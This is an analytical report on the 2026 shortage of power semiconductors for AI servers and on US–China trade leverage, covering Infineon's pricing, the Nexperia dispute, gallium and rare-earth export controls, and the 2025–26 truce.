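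The shortage first showed in investment plans, when Reuters (2026) reported on February 4 that Infineon would invest an extra €500 million in its fiscal year to September, mainly in capacity for data-centre chips. By late June, buyers were waiting more than six months for some parts (Liu, 2026, *AI server VRM shifts drive power shortages*). On July 7, the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes put standard lead times at 270 days, up from 180 (Liu, 2026, *AI server demand tightens power device supply*). Some products took about a year (钱, 2026, *AI“吃电”！20家芯片厂商集体涨价，英飞凌回应*).

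Infineon raised prices in April and announced another increase for July 1, according to TrendForce's *Infineon Announces Second 2026 Price Hike Effective July 1* (2026). Texas Instruments also planned its second increase of the year for that date. Among Chinese makers, MacMic planned to raise IGBT prices by 10%, and JieJie planned to raise MOSFET and IGBT prices by 10% to 20%. In all, about 20 chipmakers raised prices around mid-year, and the industry expected power devices to cost 10% to 25% more. In an earlier round, the prices of some power parts for AI servers had risen by as much as 85%. Liu's *Power component prices keep rising as supply tightens* (2026) reports that by mid-July, customers cared more about delivery than price.

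Cloud companies and server makers also began to reserve capacity. In August, Infineon said that several large customers had signed or were negotiating multi-year agreements worth a high single-digit number of billions of euros in total. Customers pay part of this in advance. By November, data-centre orders placed or under negotiation came to more than €10 billion, according to trend's *Infineon mit Rekordquartal und optimistischem Ausblick* (2026), though some of that may never become firm orders.

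| Infineon's fiscal year (October to September) | AI data centres | Other data centres | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, actual | €1.7 billion | €0.5 billion | €2.2 billion |
| 2027, forecast in February 2026 | €2.5 billion | not included | – |
| 2027, forecast in November 2026 | not given separately | not given separately | close to €4 billion |

Dow Jones' *Chip Maker Infineon Lifts AI Sales Goal on Strong Data-Center Demand* (2026) compares the €4 billion with the earlier €2.5 billion. This exaggerates the increase, because the older figure covered only AI and the newer one also includes other data centres. If other data centres again bring in €0.5 billion, AI would account for €3.5 billion, which is still 40% above the earlier forecast and about twice the 2026 figure.

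Infineon's profit margin has also risen in the division that makes most of its AI power parts, from 20.4% in the first quarter of 2026 to 24.9% in the second and, according to Evertiq's *Infineon expects more than 20% growth* (2026), 30.8% in the third. Fuller factories explain part of the rise, and higher prices probably explain some of the rest.

### Why supply fell behind

Suppliers entered 2026 with little in stock. Customers had overbought during the shortage of 2021 and 2022 and then spent about three years using up their stock, which gave makers little reason to expand. Industry sources quoted in Digitimes in June blamed the shortage on suppliers' thin stocks, the AI boom and a move by buyers away from Chinese suppliers. A dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, which had interrupted deliveries of its parts since October 2025, gave buyers another reason to look for alternatives.

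Power device makers find it hard to raise output quickly because many of their factories are old. Power devices don't need the smallest features, so companies still make many of them on 200-millimetre wafers, often in plants that paid for themselves years ago. Toolmakers concentrate on machines for 300-millimetre wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so the owner of a 200-millimetre plant who wants more output often has to look for used machines. A new plant for the larger wafers costs billions. Some owners are leaving the business. In 2025 TSMC decided to stop making gallium nitride chips and to close or combine some of its older lines.

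Companies that design power devices but own no factories are the most exposed. They have to book capacity at contract manufacturers and packaging plants, which were both short of it in July. In October the Taiwanese contract manufacturer PSMC was raising prices for older processes again and aiming for a 20% increase in 2027, according to Digitimes.

Makers often attribute the price rises to higher costs. Infineon has cited energy, raw materials, transport and services, and copper reached a record price in New York in May. Higher costs can explain higher prices, but not why a customer has to wait nine months instead of six. Infineon's wider margins also suggest that prices in its AI business rose faster than costs.

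Longer lead times then increase orders even when use stays the same. Suppose a server maker uses 1,000 power stages a month. With a lead time of 180 days, it needs about 6,000 on order. At 270 days it needs about 9,000, so it orders an extra 3,000 to keep production steady. If it also orders the same parts from a rival supplier, planning to cancel whichever delivery is later, the two suppliers together count the same demand twice.

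According to 钱, buyers were commonly ordering more than they needed. Infineon's order book is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Its outstanding orders rose from about €25 billion at the end of March to almost €30 billion at the end of June. It sold €4.2 billion of chips over the same period, so it must have received about €9 billion of new orders, more than twice its sales. Some of those orders were for delivery in 2027 or later, and Infineon described cancellation rates as a sign of strong demand. Prepayments make duplicate orders expensive, so the reserved AI capacity is probably more reliable than the rest of the order book.

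### Scarce and plentiful devices

Infineon expected unused capacity to cost it about €650 million, or about 4% of revenue, in its 2026 fiscal year, while it rationed parts for AI. Much of the industry's spare capacity was in plants set up for electric cars, whose sales had grown more slowly than makers had planned.

| Product | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Silicon power stages and MOSFETs for AI servers | Scarce, with long lead times and rationing |
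| High-voltage parts for electric-car motors | Too much capacity and falling prices in the spring |
| Silicon carbide wafers, 150 mm | Glut for two years, then tighter from about mid-year |
| Power parts for PCs and other consumer goods | Weak demand, so makers struggled to pass on costs |

In May Infineon said competition in high-voltage parts for electric cars was so intense that the business no longer earned an acceptable profit. It was shrinking the business and moving wafer capacity to products for AI. The Japanese maker ROHM wrote down its silicon carbide assets by ¥163 billion in the year to March, and STMicroelectronics' power division lost $99 million in the second quarter. In China, first-half profit at Starpower, which makes IGBT modules, fell by more than 70%.

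A factory can't quickly switch from car parts to power stages, because a 1,200-volt device and a 25-volt MOSFET need different wafers, layer thicknesses and packages. After a maker changes a line, customers still have to test what it produces. Silicon carbide and gallium nitride are more alike in some respects, and Infineon says it can convert its silicon carbide plant in Malaysia to gallium nitride if demand requires it.

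This also explains why published accounts of the shortage seem to conflict. James describes power-device factories as running well below capacity until 2027 or 2028, which has kept price rises orderly. In Liu's *AI drives power semiconductors into at least a two-year shortage* (2026), suppliers interviewed by Digitimes expect a long shortage and more than one further round of price increases. Lines for car parts can be idle while lines for server parts are full. The suppliers also benefit when buyers expect higher prices.

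The memory shortage has reduced demand for some power devices. Makers of PCs and networking equipment that cannot get enough memory, or have to charge too much for their products because of its price, build fewer products and need fewer MOSFETs. Liu (2026), in *AI servers squeeze MOSFET supply*, reports that weak PC demand was limiting how far MOSFET suppliers could raise prices even as AI servers used more of their output.

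### New factories

Infineon opened a €5 billion plant in Dresden on July 2, 2026, several months early. It uses 300-millimetre wafers and doubles the company's capacity at the site, although equipping it fully will take longer. Infineon plans to invest €3.0 to €3.5 billion in the year to September 2027, mostly in machines for Dresden, more silicon carbide in Malaysia and gallium nitride in Villach, Austria.

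The Villach project will cost about €1.1 billion by 2034, and production should begin by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters: Infineon CEO Seeks Customer Commitments for More Chip Capacity* (2026). Infineon's chief executive, Jochen Hanebeck, says customers must commit before the company expands further, because "there are limits to what we can shoulder". His caution is understandable after the losses on capacity for electric cars.

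Rivals are adding capacity too. Bosch finalised $225 million of US government funding in July to convert a California factory to make silicon carbide devices on 200-millimetre wafers. But Morgan Stanley expects little new capacity for ordinary MOSFETs and IGBTs over the next three years, because manufacturers are investing in AI power products. Makers of cars, motors and household appliances could therefore face shortages even after AI companies have enough power devices.

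### Did US controls push China into older chips?

Most power devices fall outside the US controls on advanced chips. The Commerce Control List covers some power switches and diodes, but only those that can run above 215 °C and exceed set voltage and current limits. Makers usually rate power devices for servers at 150 to 175 °C. A seller still needs a licence if the customer is on the Entity List. Chinese plants that make only older chips can still buy many chipmaking machines.

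Some analysts argue that the export controls increased the supply of older chips, because a Chinese company that couldn't buy tools for a 5-nanometre factory could still buy them for a 28-nanometre one, and the Chinese government had money to spend. If they are right, controls on AI processors have helped to relieve the shortage of the power devices those processors need.

The timing only partly supports the argument. Between July 2020 and August 2022, SMIC announced four factories for 28-nanometre and older chips, in Beijing, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Tianjin, with a planned capacity of about 340,000 wafers a month. All four came before the October 2022 controls. But the US government had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, before three of the four announcements, and was already keeping the most advanced tools from it. SMIC might have built more advanced factories if it had been able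 to.

Those plants make mainly logic chips, such as display drivers and microcontrollers. China's investment in power devices had causes that did not depend on American controls. The country makes most of the world's electric cars and solar equipment, both of which use a lot of IGBTs and silicon carbide, and the government has subsidised chipmaking through a national fund since 2014. Silan, a Chinese power-device maker, began production on 300-millimetre wafers in Xiamen in December 2020.

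Chinese investment has added supply in some markets. According to James, Chinese capacity was the main cause of the two-year price war in silicon carbide wafers, and ROHM named Chinese competition as one reason for its loss. Cheaper silicon carbide will help the makers of 800-volt power supplies. But Chinese companies were raising their own MOSFET prices in mid-2026, which they would have struggled to do if they had oversupplied that market. The controls may have added to the world's supply of older logic chips, but there is little sign that they relieved the shortage of MOSFETs for AI servers.

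### Tariffs on older Chinese chips

The United States discourages purchases of Chinese power devices through tariffs. In January 2025 it raised its tariff on Chinese semiconductors, including diodes and transistors, from 25% to 50%. In December 2025, after investigating China's older chips under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices, it announced a further tariff, set at zero until June 2027. The rate after that is still undecided. A separate 25% tariff on certain advanced logic chips, in force since January 2026, does not cover power devices.

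These tariffs have a limited direct effect on AI servers. An American factory that imports a $1 Chinese MOSFET pays a 50-cent tariff. If a factory in Taiwan puts the same MOSFET on a server board and ships the finished server to the United States, the tariff on Chinese chips doesn't apply. Many of the world's servers are assembled in Taiwan, Mexico and South-East Asia, so many Chinese chips can reach American data centres without incurring the tariff.

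The tariffs matter more through their effect on what buyers expect. A server maker choosing parts for a product it will sell until 2030 doesn't know what the 2027 rate will be, or whether Washington will extend the tariff to chips inside finished goods. Buying from a supplier outside China avoids that risk. If Chinese makers supply 20 of every 100 power devices and customers for five of them switch, suppliers elsewhere have to make 85 instead of 80, or 6% more. Global capacity stays the same, but Chinese factories are less busy and lead times elsewhere grow. The move away from Chinese suppliers that Digitimes reported in June probably had this effect, although nobody has measured how much of the move was due to tariffs.

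A board without Chinese chips can still depend on China for its power supply. Megmeet, a Chinese company, builds its power shelf around German transistors, while a power supply from a Taiwanese company may contain Chinese diodes. A tariff on chips does little to reduce dependence on Chinese power equipment.

### Has a missing power device delayed an AI data centre?

A shortage of power devices may have slowed AI construction in 2026, since Infineon had more orders for AI parts than it could fill. Chen (2026) warns in *Beyond GPUs* that shortages of power chips, capacitors and circuit-board materials "could slow the buildout", but identifies no delayed project. Companies seldom explain publicly why a server shipment was late, so some delays may have gone unreported.

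The evidence for other bottlenecks is better. James reports that a shortage of server CPUs slowed the assembly of systems in the second quarter, and that memory sat unused at manufacturers while they waited for processors. He considers memory, capacitors, transformers and copper to be in the shortest supply. One of Nvidia's 72-processor racks contains about 440,000 ceramic capacitors, and two companies make most of those that meet AI requirements. An Infineon executive said that one large cloud company saw the physical speed of construction as its limit.

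A developer who orders everything at once waits 128 weeks for a transformer and, at the July lead time, about 39 weeks for power devices, so the power devices arrive long before the building can use them. But server makers order much later than developers do, so a nine-month wait for MOSFETs could hold up the servers for a building that already has its electricity supply.

Higher power-chip prices are unlikely to stop AI buyers. A one-megawatt rack contains power chips worth about $175 per kilowatt, so a 25% price increase would add about $44,000 to the cost of equipment worth tens of millions of dollars. Data centres provided only 13% of Infineon's revenue in fiscal 2026, while cars accounted for more than 40% of the world's demand for power devices in 2025. AI companies can therefore grow quickly by taking capacity from much larger groups of customers. This is harder in memory, where data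 centres already buy half or more of the output. A shortage of a part with only one or two approved suppliers is a greater danger to AI companies than higher prices.

### How quickly can a design change supplier?

The time needed to switch suppliers depends on the part. Several companies make simple diodes and MOSFETs in the same standard packages, so an engineer can often replace one company's part with another's without changing the circuit board. The engineer still has to check heat, switching losses and electrical noise, which can take weeks or a few months. Many server makers do these checks in advance and approve two or three suppliers for each position.

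Power stages for processors are harder to replace. They send current and temperature readings to a controller chip, which adjusts them as the processor's load changes. Another manufacturer's stage may use different signals or have its connections in different places. The server maker then has to retune the controller or redesign the board, and test whether the voltage stays steady when the processor's current jumps by hundreds of amperes in a millionth of a second. This work can easily take six months.

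Switching to another maker's silicon carbide or gallium nitride transistor can mean redesigning the power supply around it, because makers use different control voltages and protection circuits. The redesigned power supply then needs new safety and reliability tests. Nvidia has reduced this risk by working on its 800-volt design with more than a dozen chip companies, including Infineon, Texas Instruments, STMicroelectronics and China's Innoscience.

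A new supplier also needs parts to sell. If testing takes three months and the supplier quotes a 270-day lead time, the first deliveries come about a year after the decision to switch. A buyer can save time by ordering before the tests finish, but it risks paying for parts it cannot use. Small companies can seldom afford that risk. In a shortage, the new supplier will also usually serve its existing customers first.

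Carmakers take longer still, because they test whether replacement parts can withstand years of heat, cold and vibration. Even a part from the same brand may not be a safe substitute. Nexperia's Chinese and European operations now make parts separately, with wafers from different sources, and James warns that customers who have approved parts from one can no longer assume that parts from the other will pass.

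## What can China withhold in return, and what happened when it did?

China packages many of the world's cheapest chips and extracts nearly all of the world's gallium. It also processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and in some chipmaking machines. In October 2025 it stopped exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, the Dutch maker of diodes and small transistors, and within four weeks a car factory in Mexico had to stop production. The same month, China announced broad export controls on rare earths, then suspended them in a deal that also suspended a US export control.

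### The US Affiliates Rule

BIS put Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner, on the Entity List in December 2024. At the time, a listing applied only to the named company and to branches that were not legally separate from it, so American suppliers could still sell to Nexperia.

The Affiliates Rule replaced this test with one based on ownership. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), took effect on September 29, 2025. It automatically extends the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations. Their stakes are added together, so a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another is covered. The restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed firm owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the rule applies to B even though the listed firm's economic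 share of B is only a quarter.

BIS wanted to stop listed companies from buying through new subsidiaries, which they could set up faster than BIS could list them. The rule made exporters responsible for finding out who owned their customers, and an exporter could break it without knowing. A large minority stake held by a listed company did not trigger the restrictions, but exporters had to treat it as a warning sign.

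Because Wingtech owned all of Nexperia, the US rule would have required suppliers to get licences to send Nexperia any American tools, software or parts. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), issued on October 14, says the company had a 60-day grace period. BIS suspended the rule before that period ended. The rule therefore contributed to the shortage of Nexperia's chips only indirectly, by helping to start the dispute that caused it.

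### Why the Netherlands intervened

On September 30, the day after the US rule took effect, the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. For up to a year, Nexperia would need the government's permission to move parts of the business or dismiss executives. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) attributes the order to the conduct of Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech. The government accuses him of improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity.

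A week later, on October 7, the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, suspended Zhang and gave an administrator the voting rights for nearly all of Nexperia's shares. Members of Nexperia's own board brought the case, and Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares, although many news reports described these events as a government seizure.

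American pressure probably influenced the timing. On June 12, US officials told the Dutch that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive, according to minutes quoted in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). Van Gerven's *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (2025) reports that Zhang had resisted changes that would have let Nexperia qualify as a fully Dutch company and escape the new restrictions. The American and Dutch explanations overlap. When the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered a full investigation in February 2026, it found signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation because he expected sanctions (*Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*).

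### China's ban and the wafer halt

On October 4, China's commerce ministry prohibited Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished components. Nexperia made wafers in Hamburg and Manchester but sent most of them to Dongguan in southern China for packaging and testing. About 80% of its capacity for finished products was in mainland China, and Dongguan alone accounted for 70%, according to Hazarika (2025), an analyst at S&P Global Mobility. German carmakers therefore depended on Chinese export permits even for chips made from Hamburg wafers.

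Nexperia's Dutch headquarters controlled the supply of wafers, and on October 29 it announced that it had stopped sending them directly to Dongguan. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) of November 5 says the Chinese unit had refused to pay for wafers, opened unauthorised bank accounts and told customers to pay into them. China's export ban came four days after the Dutch order. The company's dated statements put the wafer halt more than three weeks after the ban, although Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia’s standoff puts a core part of the chip supply chain* puts it before. Beijing was therefore not responding to a loss of wafers when it imposed the ban.

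Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on October 28 and cut production in the United States and Canada. It later estimated that the shortage would reduce its annual operating profit by about ¥150 billion, roughly $1 billion. Honda also halted some plants in Japan and China around the New Year. Nissan made smaller cuts in Japan. Other companies gave warnings but kept their lines running. Volkswagen said its German plants were unaffected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Automotive officials warn of 'devastating' chip storage*.

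After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30, China agreed to let exports resume and exempted automotive parts from the ban. The Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19 and called China's measures a show of goodwill. The governments had ended their part of the dispute within eight weeks, but they could not make the two halves of Nexperia work together. Carmakers' troubles continued because Nexperia's headquarters was still withholding wafers. ACEA, the European carmakers' association, had warned that there would not be enough chips without those wafers. Nexperia offered to sell wafers straight to customers, who could then arrange the packaging themselves.

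### How a two-cent chip can stop a car factory

Nexperia ships more than 110 billion parts a year and had revenue of $2.06 billion in 2024, so its average part sells for less than two cents. A car with 500 of them contains less than $10 worth. But a carmaker can't sell the car with any of them missing, because they switch window motors, protect circuits from voltage spikes and carry signals inside airbag controllers.

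Other companies, including Infineon, onsemi, ROHM and STMicroelectronics, make equivalent parts, but changing many parts at once is difficult. A car can contain hundreds of Nexperia components, in control units from several suppliers. For each unit, the supplier has to test the replacement parts and check that safety functions still work. Yole Group's *Under the hood* found Nexperia parts in equipment from almost a hundred suppliers, so some carmakers may not have known that they depended on the company.

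Rivals also needed enough capacity to replace the missing parts. If 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from Dongguan, the plant handled about 77 billion parts a year, or 1.5 billion a week. Even carmakers that had approved another supplier had to compete for its extra output. Carmakers hold small stocks of most parts to save money, so they had only weeks to find replacements. Volkswagen found a substitute supplier quickly because it had prepared a plan after the previous chip shortage, according to Yole Group.

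### Five per cent or forty?

Estimates of Nexperia's market share differ because they cover different markets. Hazarika estimates that the company has about 5% of the world market for automotive silicon discretes, which are single-function parts such as diodes and transistors. Press reports during the dispute often put its share of the market for basic automotive diodes and transistors at about 40%.

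The 5% is a share of revenue in a market that includes expensive power transistors for electric motors. The 40% usually refers to small, cheap parts, and Nexperia's share is larger when measured by number of parts than by revenue. Suppose carmakers spend $100 on discretes, $5 of it with Nexperia. If Nexperia's parts cost two cents each and rivals' parts average 25 cents, the $5 buys 250 parts and the other $95 buys 380. Nexperia then supplies 250 of the 630 parts, or about 40%. Both figures could therefore be right, although this example does not prove the 40% estimate.

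Nexperia reports a 9.8% share of its "defined markets" across all customers in 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). For a carmaker trying to keep a factory open, the number of parts matters more than their price.

### Did the ban affect AI hardware?

Servers use the same kinds of small diodes and MOSFETs in their fans, power supplies and protection circuits, but no AI server maker is known to have stopped production for lack of Nexperia's parts. More than half of the company's revenue came from parts for cars. Server makers can also change suppliers more easily than carmakers can, and they can pay more for scarce parts.

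Orders diverted from Nexperia may have indirectly lengthened the wait for AI parts. Customers who left Nexperia placed orders with its rivals, which also had growing orders from data centres. Industry insiders believe some power-chip makers expanded in 2026 because they had taken over business from Nexperia's Chinese unit, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Nobody has measured the length of any such delay.

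AI demand is tightening the supply of car chips. In November 2026 Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said the company was "totally oversubscribed" because competitors had moved capacity from basic chips to products for AI data centres. STMicroelectronics' chief executive said contract manufacturers and packaging firms were making the same shift, according to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). A ban like the one in 2025 would probably do more damage now because rivals have less spare capacity.

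### Two companies with one name

Nexperia now operates as two businesses. Its Chinese unit began looking for other wafers in late 2025 and started trial production on Chinese 300-millimetre wafers in July and August 2026. In late August it said it had complete domestic supply chains for MOSFETs and logic chips after 330 days of disruption, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). Counting back 330 days gives the date of the US Affiliates Rule. Headquarters announced the wafer halt a month after the rule, so replacing headquarters' wafers took about 300 days. But in September the unit's head said that Dongguan was still recovering and that all three main product lines should have domestic supply by the end of the year.

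The Dutch side is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia, in the Philippines and at outside manufacturers. Its 2025 revenue fell only 1%, though the split affected just the last quarter. It removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts and recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses.

Wingtech is suing Nexperia and some of its managers in China for 8 billion yuan, and a Chinese court has frozen Nexperia's shares in five Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia (2026) says it has had no control over these companies since October 2025 and does not need them for its operations. Nexperia is seeking about $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese unit in the Netherlands, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

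On November 11, 2026, the Dutch Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims in a Chinese lawsuit and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Fines could reach €300 million. Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or a minority stake. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that, according to Wingtech, the officials proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese companies and only a minority share of the rest. The officials deny that they are preparing to sell a majority stake or trying to divide the company.

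The size of Wingtech's stake matters because the Affiliates Rule depends on who owns a company, not who runs it. If BIS lets the rule return in January 2027 and Wingtech still owns at least half of Nexperia, American suppliers will need licences again, even though an administrator controls the votes. A sale that left Wingtech with a minority stake would remove that automatic restriction. BIS could also grant an exemption, which the Dutch government sought in 2025.

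### Gallium

Gallium nitride transistors make compact power converters for AI servers possible. China produced about 99% of the world's gallium in 2024, not counting recycled metal, according to the US Geological Survey. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains small amounts of gallium, which refineries can recover while processing the ore. Most of the plants that did this outside China closed when Chinese output made the metal cheap. Many countries have the ore but lack the recovery equipment.

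In August 2023, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium to any country. On December 3, 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on HBM, China banned exports of both metals, antimony and certain very hard materials to the United States.

After the licensing rule took effect, China's recorded gallium exports fell from about five tonnes in July 2023 to none in August. Shipments to other countries later resumed, but China sent no gallium directly to the United States in the first ten months of 2024. The December ban therefore mostly made an existing stoppage official. Gallium prices outside China roughly doubled between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, while Chinese buyers paid much less. The price gap suggests that export restrictions, not higher production costs, caused most of the increase.

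A gallium nitride transistor contains very little gallium. Manufacturers usually grow a layer of gallium nitride about five micrometres thick on a silicon wafer. On a 200-millimetre wafer, the layer weighs about one gram, of which 0.8 grams is gallium. If manufacturers lose four-fifths of the gallium during production, they need four grams per wafer, which costs $2.40 at $600 a kilogram. Each wafer holds thousands of transistors, so even a tenfold rise in the gallium price would add less than a cent to the cost of each one.

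The small quantities also make stockpiling easy. A factory that processes 100,000 such wafers a year would need about 400 kilograms of gallium, which would fit in a 70-litre drum. A million wafers would need four tonnes, under 1% of the more than 700 tonnes the world produced in 2024. Makers of gallium nitride power chips could outbid most other users for that amount. Companies that make radio chips, LEDs and magnets use far more gallium and would find it harder to replace the Chinese supply.

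The US government had no gallium in its strategic stockpile when the first controls began, although companies held some and recycled production scrap. In 2025 Alcoa planned to recover about 100 tonnes of gallium a year at an alumina refinery in Western Australia, and the Greek company Metlen planned to produce about 50. Together they could supply about a fifth of world output if they reached those targets. Power-supply designers can also go back to silicon or silicon carbide, but their products would be larger or less efficient.

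Germanium affects data centres mainly through optical fibre, where small amounts in the glass core help keep light inside. China produces a smaller share of refined germanium than of gallium, and Canada, Belgium and recyclers supply some of the rest. In 2024 the US Geological Survey used a model to estimate that a complete Chinese ban on exports of both metals would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01% of annual output. Individual companies could lose proportionally much more.

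### Rare earths and a clause on memory

China's rare-earth controls also came in two stages, and only the first has had much measurable effect. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Exports of rare-earth magnets in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford shut a Chicago plant for a week. One of the seven, yttrium, matters to chipmakers because yttrium oxide coatings protect the inside of etching machines from corrosive gases.

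On October 9, 2025, China announced much wider controls. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to ship listed products between countries outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the product's value. The list included magnets and the metal targets used to coat wafers. A $200 magnet assembly, for example, would need a licence if it contained 20 cents' worth of Chinese rare earths. The equivalent American threshold is usually 25%. China also claimed authority over some foreign products made with Chinese rare-earth technology, as the United States does for some foreign products made with American technology under its foreign direct product rule.

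Under the October rules, officials would decide case by case whether to allow exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 layers or more, or the machines and materials used to produce such chips. The same would apply to exports for AI with potential military uses.

The layer count in the clause fits flash memory, not DRAM, although some summaries describe the clause as a control on advanced memory in general. The newest flash chips from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have more than 256 layers, so they would have come under the clause. An HBM stack has at most 16 memory dies. It would more plausibly have come under the logic test, because some HBM4 base dies use processes finer than 14 nanometres. The clause called for case-by-case review, not a ban, and its main effect would have been to let Chinese officials delay supplies to a particular chipmaker.

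The foreign-product rules were due to take full effect on December 1, 2025, but China suspended them in November. So there is no evidence of how strictly China would have applied them, or whether it could have traced a few cents' worth of metal through foreign factories.

### The truce

| Suspended measure | Original end of suspension | Extended to |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | November 9, 2026 | January 10, 2027 |
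| China's October 2025 controls, including rare earths | November 10, 2026 | January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | November 27, 2026 | January 27, 2027 |

The two governments presented the first suspensions as parts of one deal. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes the American suspension as an exchange for Chinese concessions. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China later extended its pause on the October controls on November 9, 2026, the same day the American extension took effect, as part of a wider set of suspensions while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal.

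The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and included instructions to restore every part of it afterward, so the rule returns automatically unless the bureau acts. China's suspensions also have fixed end dates. Companies therefore have reason to keep checking who owns their customers and stockpiling metals during the truce.

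The suspensions leave many restrictions in force. Wingtech is still on the Entity List, and the US controls on HBM still apply. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that China still bans sales of dual-use goods to American military users. Civilian buyers still need Chinese licences for gallium and germanium. The November 2025 suspension covered only the October measures, not the April 2025 rare-earth controls, although AsiaOne's account could be read to mean that China paused those too.

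If the truce ends, the gallium ban will return 17 days after the other measures unless Beijing acts sooner. The gap probably comes from separate announcements in 2025, since the original end dates were also about 17 days apart.

### YMTC's bonding patents

China may also have some influence over patents that Korean memory makers need. According to Chen, Samsung already licenses YMTC's patents on hybrid bonding, SK Hynix was said to be in talks for a licence, and YMTC is suing Micron for patent infringement.

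Patents give China less leverage than materials do. A factory that can't get gallium eventually runs out, but one that loses a patent licence still has the knowledge and machines to keep producing until a court orders it to stop. Patents apply country by country, so YMTC would have to sue Samsung in Korea or the United States to stop production or imports there. American courts often award money instead of banning a product, especially when the patent owner has been willing to license the technology.

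Beijing could make new patent licences harder to get. Chinese law treats licensing a patent to a foreign company as a technology export, which the government can restrict. Restrictions would put more pressure on SK Hynix, if it still lacks a licence, than on Samsung, whose existing contract gives it some protection. A refusal could raise legal costs or lead a company to redesign a product.

For now the risk mainly concerns flash memory, where YMTC has used hybrid bonding for years. The Korean companies could become more exposed if they adopt the method for taller HBM stacks. But others also own important patents in this field, including the American licensing firm Adeia, which has a large collection, and manufacturers have developed their own methods.

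### Did the threats change US policy?

China's threats probably helped get the Affiliates Rule suspended. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025), the rule had been in force for a month when the Treasury Secretary announced in a television interview that it would be suspended. BIS, which had written the rule, published the suspension later. It gave no security reason and said only that it would keep evaluating the issue. If BIS had found a flaw in the rule, it would more likely have amended it than scheduled the same text to return a year later.

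China offered to ease both the Nexperia ban and the October rare-earth controls in the same talks, so it is hard to tell from the outcome which mattered more or what either would have achieved alone. The Nexperia ban was already stopping car production, but the rare-earth controls could have affected many more industries, including American defence.

Washington had other reasons to make a deal. President Trump had threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, which would have raised prices for American buyers, and he wanted China to buy more American farm products. American exporters disliked having to investigate their customers' owners. BIS estimated that the suspension would save only 245 licence applications in a year, but that figure leaves out the cost of checking ownership and the sales that cautious companies would have abandoned.

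An earlier exchange is weaker evidence of Chinese influence than it looks, because it only restored the previous US policy. In late May 2025, after China's first rare-earth controls had begun to disrupt factories, the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, apparently to gain bargaining power. It lifted the restrictions in early July, when China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports.

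The gallium ban achieved much less. China announced it one day after the HBM controls. Two years later those controls are still in force, even though Beijing also asked Washington to relax them in the 2025 trade talks. Despite the truce, BIS extended its controls on advanced processors in November 2026 to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies.

Other American decisions during the truce are harder to attribute to Chinese pressure. BIS has not put CXMT on the Entity List, possibly for fear of Chinese retaliation, but officials had already taken it off a draft list in 2024, before the rare-earth controls. About a month into the truce, the US decided to allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. Nvidia had lobbied for such sales, the US government stood to earn money from them, and China then turned most of the chips away, so Chinese pressure is a poor explanation for this decision.

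These cases suggest that China has been better at delaying new US controls than at removing established ones. Washington could suspend the month-old Affiliates Rule with little political damage, whereas the HBM controls have firm support in Congress and restrict memory that China still cannot make in volume. The Dutch government gave way more visibly, suspending its order once Chinese exports had begun to resume, though by then a court had taken control of Nexperia away from Wingtech.

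## Which links beyond advanced logic give the most leverage over AI hardware?

A government gains power over foreign companies when the goods, money or data they need pass through a few places it can regulate. Farrell and Newman (2019) call these places hubs in *Weaponised interdependence*. Hubs usually form without government planning, because people save money by using whatever most others already use. For example, nearly all international banks send payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that served about 11,000 institutions in 2016.

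A government that controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub. They call this the chokepoint effect, and export controls mainly rely on it.

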